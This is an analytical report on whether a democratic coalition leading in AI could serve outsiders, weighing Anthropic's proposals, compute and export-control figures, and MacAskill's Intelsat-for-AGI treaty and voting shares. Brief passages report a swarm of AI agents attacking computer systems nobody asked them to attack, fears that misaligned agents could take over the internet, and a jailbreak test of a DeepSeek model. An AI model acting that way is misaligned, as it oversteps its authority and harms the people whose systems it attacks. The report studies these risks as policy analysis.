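# Whether a coalition of democracies holding advanced AI can serve all of humanity

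## What the question asks and who would be affected

Several leaders of AI companies and some researchers want a group of allied democracies to build the most powerful artificial intelligence before anyone else and stay ahead. Members would share advanced chips and the machines that make them, keep both from governments they regard as adversaries (China's above all), and offer benefits to countries that join. Supporters say the coalition would protect everyone, including people in the countries it shuts out. Critics answer that powerful states have long described their own dominance as a service to others.

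A woman in a hospital in Chengdu, in south-western China, might have a disease that no existing drug can treat. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading American AI company, thinks AI is likely to produce drug candidates for such diseases. He suggests that the members of a democratic coalition align their rules for approving medicines so that the new drugs arrive sooner. He also wants the benefits to reach developing countries, but he does not say what would reach Chengdu. The woman might get her drug in the same year as a patient in Lyon, five years later, or never. That would depend largely on whether the coalition's companies may sell it in China and whether Chinese laboratories have the computing power to find it themselves.

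She also lives under a government that censors speech and watches its citizens, and more capable AI would let it do both more thoroughly. To serve all of humanity, the coalition has to serve her too, and a policy that keeps AI from Beijing could both deny her a treatment and spare her some surveillance.

### Three groups of people

In this report, the *democratic coalition*, or *bloc*, is a group of allied democracies that jointly holds advanced AI or leads in it. An *outsider* is anyone who lives in a non-member state.

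Citizens of member states have the least to fear from the bloc. They would probably get the new drugs first, and they could use courts and elections to challenge their governments' misuse of AI. Those protections are incomplete, and Amodei himself devotes a good part of his essay to the danger that a government or an AI company could use AI to seize power at home.

People in non-aligned states, perhaps Kenya or Brazil, live under governments that are neither members of the bloc nor its adversaries. These governments can bargain with both sides, and most versions of the plan leave them a way to join, but their bargaining position is weak. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal describes a world that the United States and China dominate, in which middle powers such as India and the European Union hope to find some advantage of their own. If building the best models continues to require huge sums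 and AI begins to improve AI, he expects the middle powers never to catch up, and he is even more doubtful about poorer countries. He adds that private technology companies could cut off a weaker state's access to models or computing power in a tax dispute.

The woman in Chengdu belongs to a *rival population*, meaning the people of a *rival state*, one that the bloc treats as an adversary and tries to keep behind. In *2028* (2026), a paper on American and Chinese prospects in AI, Anthropic says that its concern is with the Chinese Communist Party and that it does not wish to harm the interests of the Chinese people. This distinction is much harder to apply to a shipment of chips than to state in writing, because the same rack of chips can be used to read cancer scans and to filter political speech.

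Amodei wants it to become "less and less attractive" to be outside the coalition, so that more countries join. Brazil's government can weigh that pressure and answer to its voters for the choice. The woman in Chengdu cannot vote to join the coalition or to remove her government, so she lives with the consequences of staying outside without having any part in the decision. No one in the negotiations represents her either, because the coalition's leaders answer to their own electorates and the Chinese government negotiates for itself. The plan also includes mutual defence with AI-powered drones and AI-driven weapons research, which the coalition would use against her country in a war.

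Yet rival populations may also have the most to gain. Anthropic argues that repression has always needed large numbers of people to carry it out, and that powerful AI could remove that need. The company cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have already combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications on a scale that human officers alone could not manage. If that argument is right, a Chinese lead in AI would hurt Chinese people first. The case is hard because the same act of *denial* (keeping chips, chip-making tools or AI models from a state) can both injure and protect a person whom nobody has consulted.

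### What it could mean to serve everyone

People who say a coalition would "serve all of humanity" can mean at least three different things, and much of the argument comes from switching between these meanings.

The least demanding claim is that outsiders would end up better off than under the realistic alternatives. This *welfare test* concerns only results, such as whether the woman in Chengdu gets her drug, how closely the state watches her, and whether there is a war. The answer depends on which alternatives are considered. Anthropic compares two futures for 2028, one in which democracies hold a commanding lead and one in which Chinese companies have nearly caught up or gone ahead. Someone else might compare the commanding lead with a joint international project, or with an agreement to go slower, and reach a different verdict on the same facts. The test also does not specify who has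 to gain. A policy can improve the average outsider's prospects while one patient still dies of a disease that doctors across the border can cure.

A more demanding claim is that outsiders would hold guarantees that the bloc cannot withdraw at will. Suppose the bloc sells the new drug to Chinese hospitals at cost for ten years. Then a member state elects a different government, or ships collide in the Taiwan Strait, and the sales stop. The arrangement did well on the welfare test for ten years, but it failed the *guarantee test* from the first day because the supply depended on the bloc's good will. Political philosophers call this condition *domination*, which means being subject to a power that can interfere with you whenever it likes, even if it chooses not to.

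The *voice test* is whether outsiders have a say in what the bloc does. That say can be anything from a hearing to a veto, and it matters who has it. A seat on an international board would give the Chinese government a voice, but it might do little for a patient in Chengdu and less for a prisoner in Xinjiang.

A bloc can pass the welfare test and fail the other two, roughly as a generous empire does. A world body that gave every government a vote could pass the voice test, at least on paper, but fail the welfare test by deadlocking while people died for lack of a drug.

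Two terms from the debate correspond to these tests. In ordinary law, a *trustee* holds property for another person, the *beneficiary*, and must manage it for that person's good. A beneficiary can take a trustee who cheats to court, so the arrangement includes a guarantee. An impartial trustee of advanced AI would have to count each person's interests equally, whatever their nationality, which is a lot to ask of governments elected by their own citizens. *Hegemony* is the dominance of one state or bloc over others, strong enough to set the terms on which they live. Its defenders call it *benevolent* when they think it is good for the people under it. A benevolent hegemon might hand out the same medicines as a trustee, but nothing would guarantee that it kept doing so if it changed its mind.

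### The gap in late 2026

American companies lead in AI, but not by much on publicly available models. The most useful recent figures come from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that make up the finished model, so that anyone can download and run it on their own machines. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers also release the training data and code. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, and customers can use it only as long as the owner lets them.

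Raschka took the best open-weight model's score and counted how many days earlier a closed model on public sale had first matched it. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a score an earlier Anthropic model had reached 93 days before. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

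This figure compares open models with closed ones, but Kimi happens to be Chinese and the leader American, so the best public Chinese model can be at most about three months behind on this index. The figure excludes models that companies keep to themselves, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private. It also fluctuates. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until the next release. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model ranked second on another Artificial Analysis index in October, with 55 points to the leader's 58. The research group Epoch AI, using its own measure, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by four months on average since January 2026.

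A model can be close to the frontier overall but far behind in a particular skill. In July the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), of the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. By Raschka's count, K3 had come out 95 days behind the frontier. It scored 32.2 per cent in the tests of cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Moonshot has since replaced K3, so those figures don't show how large the gap is today.

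The gap is far greater in *compute*, the advanced chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This bottleneck is one reason a handful of governments can hope to control the supply. Their main tool is the *export control*, a rule that bans companies from selling certain goods to certain foreign buyers or requires a licence to do so. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022 (Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026).

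Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips made there. That leaves roughly 18 per cent for all other countries, both rich allies and poor non-aligned ones.

Individual sites differ even more. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite photographs of its cooling units to work out how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips would fill them. They put its capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s (Nvidia's 2022 chip, the usual unit of comparison), with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about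 14 times as much. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

China is much shorter of chips than of electricity or buildings. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put its data centres at over 24 gigawatts of capacity, a little less than half the 56 gigawatts in the United States. But Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with about 6 million for Nvidia, and its flagship has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the number of chips by the power of each and find that Huawei's total is roughly 25 times smaller than Nvidia's. They think Huawei will probably stay about four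 years behind until 2030.

Chinese companies are short of compute, yet their models are close to the best. Anthropic attributes this to their talent, gaps in the export controls, and *distillation*, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic sells competing models, so it has an interest in this explanation, but part of it has independent support. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, though the true figure could be anywhere between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Anthropic wants governments to close these routes and extend a lead that it estimated in May at "at least several months" to between 12 and 24 months, which would be a sizeable change for the woman in Chengdu.

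No coalition of democracies holds advanced AI yet. American companies hold the leading models and operate under American law. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Compute Coalition* that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. The United States has brought partners into Pax Silica, a group focused on chip and AI supply chains, while China promotes its own international AI organisation.

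The best models that an outsider can download and keep come from China. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. A hospital in Nairobi that runs Kimi, a Chinese model, on its own machines has more secure access than a subscription to a closed model would give it, because neither Washington nor Beijing can easily take the model back. But the hospital still needs chips to run it, and Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves.

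## The case that a democratic lead protects everyone

A two-year lead in AI for the democracies is easier to justify to a Dutch or American voter than to a hospital in Nairobi or a patient in Chengdu, who would be outside the bloc. Amodei and Anthropic have made the fullest attempt to justify it to outsiders, in essays and papers from October 2024 to November 2026. Their argument changed over those two years, most of all in what it offered to countries outside the bloc.

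### From entente to pacing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of the case in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He wanted the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence first, with a lead of a year or two instead of a month or two, so that they would have time to make it safe.

Amodei named this the *entente strategy* that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the good that AI could do. A coalition of democracies would use its lead in AI and its control of chips to become militarily superior. It would also offer a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support, until even its adversaries would do better to stop competing and take the same deal. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year in which the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand. The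 physicist Max Tegmark reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that others privately call the strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

The 2024 plan was also meant to benefit people living under the adversaries' governments. Corr (2025) explains in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* that AI would get information past the censors, and better-informed Chinese citizens would then win democratic reforms for themselves. Corr thinks this is possible if the democracies secure a monopoly over the most powerful AI.

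In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei turned from the benefits of AI to its dangers, including what he called a "global totalitarian dictatorship" (quoted in Futurism's *In Excelsis AI*). He opposed selling any chips, chip-making tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. He also wanted democracies to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Such disruption could also affect the people who live in those countries.

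In the favourable scenario that Anthropic published in May, the American lead has reached the hoped-for 12 to 24 months and is still growing, so China gets the equivalent of a 2028 model in 2029 or 2030. In this scenario, Chinese AI companies no longer compete for customers outside a small group of autocracies.

A month later Amodei listed six operating goals for a coalition. They offer quite different things to people inside and outside it.

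| Goal | What members would do | What outsiders would get |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain | Share chips and chip-making equipment freely | Adversaries get neither |
| AI risks | Adopt compatible safety rules and track misuse together | Fewer attacks and accidents, if the rules work |
| AI benefits | Align trade and regulation so that the gains spread faster | Possible help for developing countries |
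| Mutual defence | Pool AI-driven cyberdefence, drones, manufacturing and intelligence | No protection, and adversaries face the weapons |
| Rejection of AI-powered repression | Renounce it and adopt safeguards at home | Protection for people whose governments join |
| Macroeconomic cooperation | Coordinate support when AI destroys jobs | No stated benefit |

The coalition would start with democracies and later admit less like-minded countries that meet its standards. Amodei hopes the whole world will eventually join. If it doesn't, he thinks the coalition will still leave democracies in the best position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stay committed to repression.

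In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei calls for everyone to slow down, mainly because AI has begun to speed up the building of better AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democracies also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

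That last step is a change from early 2025, when he told the newsletter ChinaTalk that he was fairly sceptical about cooperation with China, though he thought it worth trying. He said then that only very strong evidence of danger could persuade two competing superpowers to pause. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he still wants the United States to keep its export controls while it talks to China about safety, and he still thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

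### The argument in steps

Put in order, the case runs roughly as follows.

1. Powerful AI will become the main source of military and economic power.
2. Some state or group of states will lead in it, because nobody can get everyone to stop.
3. AI frees autocrats from their dependence on human enforcers, so an autocracy that has it could make its repression permanent and export it.
4. Courts, elections and civil liberties restrain democratic governments at home, which makes them safer holders of the same power.
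5. A clear lead gives democracies time to make AI safe and a strong hand in talks with their rivals.
6. The benefits then spread outward as more countries join.
7. A democratic lead is therefore better for everyone, including people who live under rival governments.

The claim about courts and elections applies only to the coalition's members, so the case for outsiders rests on the claims about enforcers, about time and bargaining, and about the spread of benefits. If those fail, a democratic lead may still be good for democracies, but there is no longer a case that it benefits outsiders such as the woman in Chengdu.

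The claim about power affects everyone, but it doesn't favour any particular leader. Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that outdoes Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for weeks at a time and runs in millions of copies. He imagines a "country" of 100 million such geniuses in a data centre, with, for example, 10 million working on military strategy and 10 million on drones. A nation just three years behind, he writes, could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

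If that is right, a bloc with a growing two-year lead would be in much the same position towards Brazil and Kenya as towards China. The more powerful AI turns out to be, the more outsiders have to fear from any lead, whether China's or anyone else's. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a long commentary on the January essay, supports the export controls but says the country most likely to impose its will on others through AI is presumably the United States.

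The case for a democratic lead assumes that someone has to lead. Amodei calls a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told the US Senate that the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" in critical technologies and has no interest in coexistence (Chhabra 2025). If that is right, the practical choice is between leaders. But this is a company official's reading of Beijing's aims, and the case depends heavily on it, because there would be more than two choices if China were willing to settle for parity or joint limits.

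Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line and describes an open-ended contest instead, so a patient waiting for the contest to end would have no date to look forward to. Amodei was more definite in his ChinaTalk interview, where he expected the critical period to fall in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest, and thought Chinese chip makers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years. He does not say in any of his later proposals what would happen to the chip restrictions after the critical period.

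### Repression without enforcers

The argument that AI could make autocracy permanent is the strongest one for people in rival autocracies, because it gives them their own reason to want their government to lose the AI race. Human enforcers sometimes take bribes, look away when they recognise a neighbour's son, or refuse to fire on a crowd. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that there is often a limit to how inhumane human enforcers will be, and that an AI-enabled autocracy would have no such limit. If software reads every message and armed drones obey every command, an unpopular government could survive without anyone's loyalty, and later generations might never get the chance to overthrow it.

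Researchers writing in The Strategist, the site of an Australian think tank, find that AI now does much of China's online censorship and makes filtering faster and cheaper. They also find that Chinese language models censor images as well as text, and that the government pays for advanced models in Uyghur and Tibetan. *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an interview in Global Issues, describes AI systems that recommend sentences in courts without judicial independence, where defence lawyers cannot examine how the software reached its answer. People who think someone may be watching censor themselves even in private messages. Uyghurs, Tibetans, Mongolians and Koreans are affected most.

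The evidence that human enforcers have become unnecessary is much weaker. The Party still relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials, small police stations and informants, as PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* points out. Repression can also make censorship algorithms worse at recognising forbidden speech. Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that people who fear punishment stop writing openly and switch to puns, homophones and coded phrases, so the algorithms have fewer examples of forbidden speech to learn from.

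The Chinese government has also loosened its control under pressure. In November 2022, after nearly three years of strict covid lockdowns, protesters across the country held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to ban. On 7 December, with the economy and local administration under strain, Beijing announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes this as part of a cycle in which the state tightens control around sensitive moments and then abruptly loosens it.

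These examples are evidence against the idea that China has already built an unbreakable system. They are weaker evidence against Amodei's claim, which is about AI that could do almost any job a censor or an informant does. A model that can interpret puns as well as a native speaker may not need thousands of examples of each one. AI seems likely to make repression cheaper, but no one knows whether it can make repression permanent, because no government has yet had AI capable of replacing its enforcers.

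In Anthropic's favourable scenario, China still gets the equivalent of a 2028 model, only one or two years late. If a 2028 model is good enough to replace the police informant, the Party can replace its informants by 2030. It would be behind the United States, but just as strong relative to its own citizens, who would have no better AI with which to resist it. The delay helps people in China only if something changes in the meantime: the lead keeps growing until Chinese models never reach the dangerous level, the bloc bargains for limits on surveillance, or the government reforms. Anthropic does say that the leading AI systems in this future make it harder for authoritarian states to violate rights, but it does not explain how American models would restrain a police force that uses Chinese ones.

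The argument is easier to follow when applied to people outside China. According to Anthropic, China's exports of surveillance technology have already helped autocrats in other countries stifle dissent. A weaker Chinese AI industry would have less to sell them, though they can also buy surveillance technology from other countries.

### What the lead would buy, and for whom

Amodei has proposed several limits on what democratic governments may do with AI at home. In the passages of his January essay that Mowshowitz reproduces, he rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda by democracies against their own people. He considers autonomous weapons and AI for strategic decisions harder cases because both have legitimate uses in defence. In June he also proposed that the United States ban fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement, stop agencies from buying citizens' data in bulk,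 and give anyone facing government action a right to AI as good as the government's.

Almost all of these protections apply only at home. Amodei finds no justification for using fully autonomous weapons against Americans, but he accepts their use against foreign adversaries such as an invading Russia. A person in Chengdu could not challenge an American surveillance model in an American court. A government's restraint at home is some, though indirect, evidence of how it will behave abroad, because voters tend to punish their leaders for harm to the voters themselves.

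Even whether a democratic lead would protect the democracies' own citizens is disputed. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) quotes Amodei's statement that AI must answer to legitimate democratic processes, and objects that nobody voted for AI companies to build machines to replace people.

The duty on members to reject AI-powered repression reaches beyond today's democracies. An elected but heavy-handed government that wanted to join to buy chips would have to give up such repression and adopt safeguards like those proposed for the United States, and its citizens might gain more from that than from the chips. But Amodei also promises every member full authority over its own affairs, and he does not say who would inspect a member's police or expel a government that cheated. The duty also would not help people whose governments never apply.

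The claim that a lead buys time for safety work applies more directly to people outside the coalition. A runaway AI system or an engineered virus would not stop at the coalition's borders, so a safer AI industry in California protects people in Chengdu too. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the whole internet, which Chinese hospitals also use. In the ChinaTalk interview, he said that if democracies were two years ahead, they might spend six months making their systems safe and still be in front. If the two sides were level, neither could pause without falling behind. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

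Anthropic adds that safety depends on who leads. Only 3 of China's 13 top AI laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. The US government's AI testing centre found that a DeepSeek model obeyed 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the comparison. The test measured deliberate misuse, however, and the models are now old. The incident that alarmed Amodei in 2026 involved an American company's agents acting on their own, and he reports milder cases at Anthropic.

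A lead long enough to allow a pause is also hard to get. A six-month pause would last about twice as long as Raschka's 93-day gap between public models, so it would use up the lead unless the American laboratories' unreleased models are much further ahead. Amodei now speaks of gaining an extra year or two, which is as long as the entire lead Anthropic hopes to build. This shortage of time may explain why his plan came to include Beijing. Critics add that pursuing a lead speeds up the race it is supposed to calm.

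Anthropic thinks a lead would also give the United States leverage in negotiations with Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. That list does not include the release of prisoners or limits on surveillance inside China. A bloc that meant to serve the Chinese people would presumably ask for both, but the proposal doesn't commit it to use its leverage on them when it could get a better trade deal instead.

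The spread of benefits is the least developed step in the argument. In the June essay, Amodei mentions developing countries in a single sentence about "beneficial deployment", while most of the goal concerns faster diffusion within the coalition. Countries outside the coalition can use much of AI companies' safety research for free, because the companies publish it. ChinaTalk records Amodei saying that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's methods. But Chhabra told the Senate that since September 2025 Anthropic has denied access to its models to users in China and to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world.

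### The Party and the people

Anthropic singles out the Chinese Communist Party, not the Chinese people, because no other regime is as able to use AI to entrench authoritarian rule. It expects that if repressive regimes set the AI frontier, this would not go well for "those regimes' own citizens or anyone else". Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also thinks the Chinese people are the most likely victims.

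The distinction between the Chinese Communist Party and the Chinese people is reasonable. A government that fears its citizens can gain from things that hurt them, and someone can want the Party to have less power without wishing harm to ordinary citizens. Drawing the distinction is also better than treating 1.4 billion people as a hostile mass. But weakening the Party does not always help the people. A new surveillance system strengthens the Party at their expense, while a cheap cancer drug would help them and might also make the Party more popular.

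Anthropic's account of the competition does not separate the welfare of Chinese people from the strength of their country. The company names four "fronts": the ability of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and political stability while AI changes the economy. It includes fast commercial adoption in China in the bad scenario because that shifts the balance of power towards Beijing. Taken literally, this means that a Chinese hospital that quickly adopts AI adds to the problem. So would a Chinese government that kept laid-off workers housed and fed, since Anthropic counts stability as an advantage for whoever achieves it. The company surely does not want Chinese patients to go untreated or Chinese workers to go hungry.

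The plan offers rival populations less in 2026 than it did in 2024. They would benefit if the lead makes AI safer, and their country could join once its government met the coalition's standards. The hope that AI would bring them uncensored information, prominent in the 2024 plan, is missing from both the May paper and the June essay. Neither text addresses what happens to people whose government refuses to change. The plan is to contain and outcompete such governments, but people living under them will still fall ill and lose their jobs. The plan includes no provision for selling them medicines and no time limit on the restrictions.

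Supporters might answer that such details don't belong in a strategy paper, and that democracies would be generous once they were secure. Democracies might well be generous, but the patient in Chengdu would then depend on that generosity, so the plan would still fail the guarantee test.

### The alternatives left out of the comparison

If the argument's claims about power, repression and safety are all correct, outsiders would do better under a democratic lead than under a Chinese one. This result is important, and for Uyghurs and Taiwanese people it may matter more than any other. But it does not show that a democratic lead would be better than other alternatives, or that it would benefit everyone.

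Anthropic pairs each of its two futures with a set of policies. The commanding lead comes with tighter export controls, action against the copying of American models and a push to sell American AI abroad, while the close race comes with loose controls. Someone who accepts the company's whole analysis of the Party could still want a third set, with the same controls on chips for the largest data centres but guaranteed access to medicines and medical AI. This might protect democracies nearly as well and would do far more for patients in China. Because the paper does not include such a future, we cannot tell from its comparison whether the harsher terms are necessary.

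A joint project or an agreement to go slower might fail, and so might a lead that the bloc holds for a few years and then gives up. Beijing could cheat on an agreement, and Amodei takes the difficulty of verification seriously. But these alternatives should still be compared with a democratic lead, taking into account the chance that they fail and the chance that the lead's holders abuse it or that its benefits never arrive. If a verified agreement would be much better for outsiders and has a fair chance of success, outsiders lose something when a plan makes it less likely, even if that plan is better for them than a Chinese lead.

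Amodei himself has added to the alternatives. In his September 2026 plan, he tries to combine an American lead with limits that both the United States and China accept. In November he welcomed a new hotline on which the two governments can report AI incidents to each other. That gives China's government a small say in how the two countries handle AI, but Chinese citizens would hear about an incident only if one of the governments chose to tell them.

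## A temporary coalition that gives outsiders guarantees

In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) propose instead that a coalition of democracies lead in AI, make firm promises to everyone outside it and renegotiate its own powers by a fixed date. William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Rose Hadshar work at Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI.

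Amodei mostly offers benefits to governments that join his coalition. MacAskill and Hadshar would also offer them to governments that stay outside, on the condition that those governments stop training frontier models. If China's government met that condition, a hospital in Chengdu could buy a drug designed by the coalition's AI, even if China held no elections and never joined.

### From AI project to world government

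Forethought defines *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. Whoever builds it first has to choose the rules it follows and who may change them. The obvious choice is to give the project's own board the final say over those rules, but the board would also control any later AI that the first one helped to build.

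If AGI speeds up AI research enough, the project might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate every other power. MacAskill and Hadshar imagine that the project could automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building similar AI. It would then govern the world without anyone having voted for it, and though it might hand power back, nobody could make it do so.

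They don't treat this as certain, since progress might run into bottlenecks or competitors might soon catch up. They argue only that the possibility makes some arrangements more attractive. Forethought published the work as part of a line of research it does not plan to continue.

Advocates of a temporary coalition would rather have governments than a company's shareholders on a board that might end up governing the world. They want several governments on it so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. They want the arrangement to be temporary because they expect people to design a better one after more thought and with AI's help. They also want outsiders to receive large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty, partly for fairness but mainly for self-protection. A government that expects a foreign AI project to rule it may steal the model,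 skip safety tests to catch up, or bomb the data centres.

### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill developed these ideas into a detailed plan, with a draft treaty in plain English, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the plan *Intelsat for AGI*, after the organisation that built the first global satellite network.

Nine countries would found the project. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share secret intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, are essential to the chip supply chain. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, the home of TSMC, to make it easier for China to take part. He leaves out China because he presumes the United States would refuse to include it. Both could still buy in as ordinary members, and so could companies worth more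 than $1 trillion.

Members would agree to stop training frontier models on their own. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10^27 calculations per model, though the project could change that limit later. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than they would otherwise be. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. In return, the world would have a single developer far enough ahead of everyone else to pause for months at a time.

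The plan sorts countries into three groups.

| Status | What the country must do | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Member | Invest, obey the project's rules and train frontier models only with permission | Profits, influence over decisions and the right to buy frontier chips, as well as the benefits in the next row |
| Non-member in good standing | Train no model above the limit without permission, and make no cyberattacks or other attacks on members | A share of the profits, paid access to some models, trade in AI products, a promise that nobody will use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty, and a fair share of newly valuable resources |
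| Not in good standing | (Has broken one of those conditions) | No AI-related trade |

Good standing would be much better for the woman in Chengdu than Amodei's plan to contain and outcompete governments like hers. Her hospital could buy the drug and pay to use the project's models over the internet. It could not count on buying frontier chips, because the draft lists that right only for members. Good standing also would not protect her from her own government. The conditions don't cover how a state treats its citizens, so the police could keep watching her with any model below the limit.

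She would also bear the penalty if officials in Beijing secretly trained a model that was too large. The project would cut China off from "any AI-related trade", and the draft makes no exception for medicine, so she would lose her drug because of a decision she could neither influence nor know about.

A hospital in Nairobi can now download Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, and keep it. If China were in good standing, it would no longer train open-weight models above the limit, and the project would release the parameters of its own models only after a special vote. The hospital would probably get better AI than it has now, but it would have to buy it from the only supplier.

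### Counting the votes

The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. The plan reserves another 10 per cent for countries in good standing, half split equally among them and half according to population. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Votes are allocated by ownership, but only countries can vote.

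A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company, setting limits on what the AI's developers may instruct it to do (for example, a ban on making it loyal to one country or person), releasing models, removing a country's good standing and changing the treaty. The plan's main text also requires two-thirds of the founders (six of nine) to agree to major decisions, but the draft treaty omits this condition.

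The founders together hold 67 per cent, just over the 66.7 per cent that a major decision needs. If they all agreed, they could pass anything, even if every other government objected. If a founder with more than a third of a percentage point refused, the rest would need support from a non-founder.

That calculation assumes that every share votes, which may not be the case. Shares bought by companies carry no votes, and neither do unsold shares. The draft is also unclear about whether the reserved 10 per cent votes, because it ties votes to ownership but lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. The American share of the votes depends heavily on both points.

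| Who buys the 23 per cent | Do reserved shares vote? | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Yes | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Companies, or nobody yet | Yes | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Governments | No | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Companies, or nobody yet | No | 77.6% | 100% |

When companies hold the shares, or nobody does, the United States has two-thirds of the votes. To prevent this, other governments would have to buy more than 1 of the 23 percentage points if reserved shares carry votes, and more than 11 if they don't. The United States would still need five other founders to agree under the main text, but it could make even major decisions alone under the draft treaty. It would probably have this power at the start, before the project had sold many shares.

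China would get very little from the reserved shares. Suppose all 193 members of the United Nations are in good standing and China has 1.41 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people. It would receive about 0.03 per cent as a member country and 0.86 per cent for its population, or 0.89 per cent altogether. A seat on the board requires more than 1 per cent of the investment. Even if the founders took nothing from the reserved pool, China would still fall short at about 0.97 per cent. Shares it received without paying also might not count as investment at all. China could buy more shares and join, but a two-thirds vote could turn it away.

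Each American's share would be about 240 times that of each person in China. If the project paid out $1 trillion in profits one year, each American would get about $1,500 and each person in China about $6. Kenyans would get about $11 each, because the equal split between countries favours small ones. MacAskill and Hadshar reject one vote per country as arbitrary and "very non-democratic", because about 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. MacAskill's own plan is worse by that standard.

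Whether the promises would last matters more to outsiders than the money. Changing the treaty is a major decision, which takes a two-thirds vote, so the founders could use their 67 per cent to shrink the reserved pool, withdraw the promise about sovereignty or postpone the expiry date. They could also vote that a country had lost its good standing. The draft names no court in which that country could appeal, and it leaves enforcement to the same two-thirds vote. Outsiders would have a written promise, which is more than Amodei offers them, but the founders could withdraw it. The draft therefore falls short of the guarantee test, regardless of whether it would satisfy the duties of a trustee.

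MacAskill does propose physical limits on the United States. Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches that could shut down the data centres. If engineers can make it work, the project would also encrypt its models' parameters and give each founder a piece, so that nobody could unlock a model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures might do more than any voting rule to stop an American president from seizing the project. But the draft treaty mentions neither the kill switches nor the encryption, and only the founders would control them.

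### What happened to the first Intelsat

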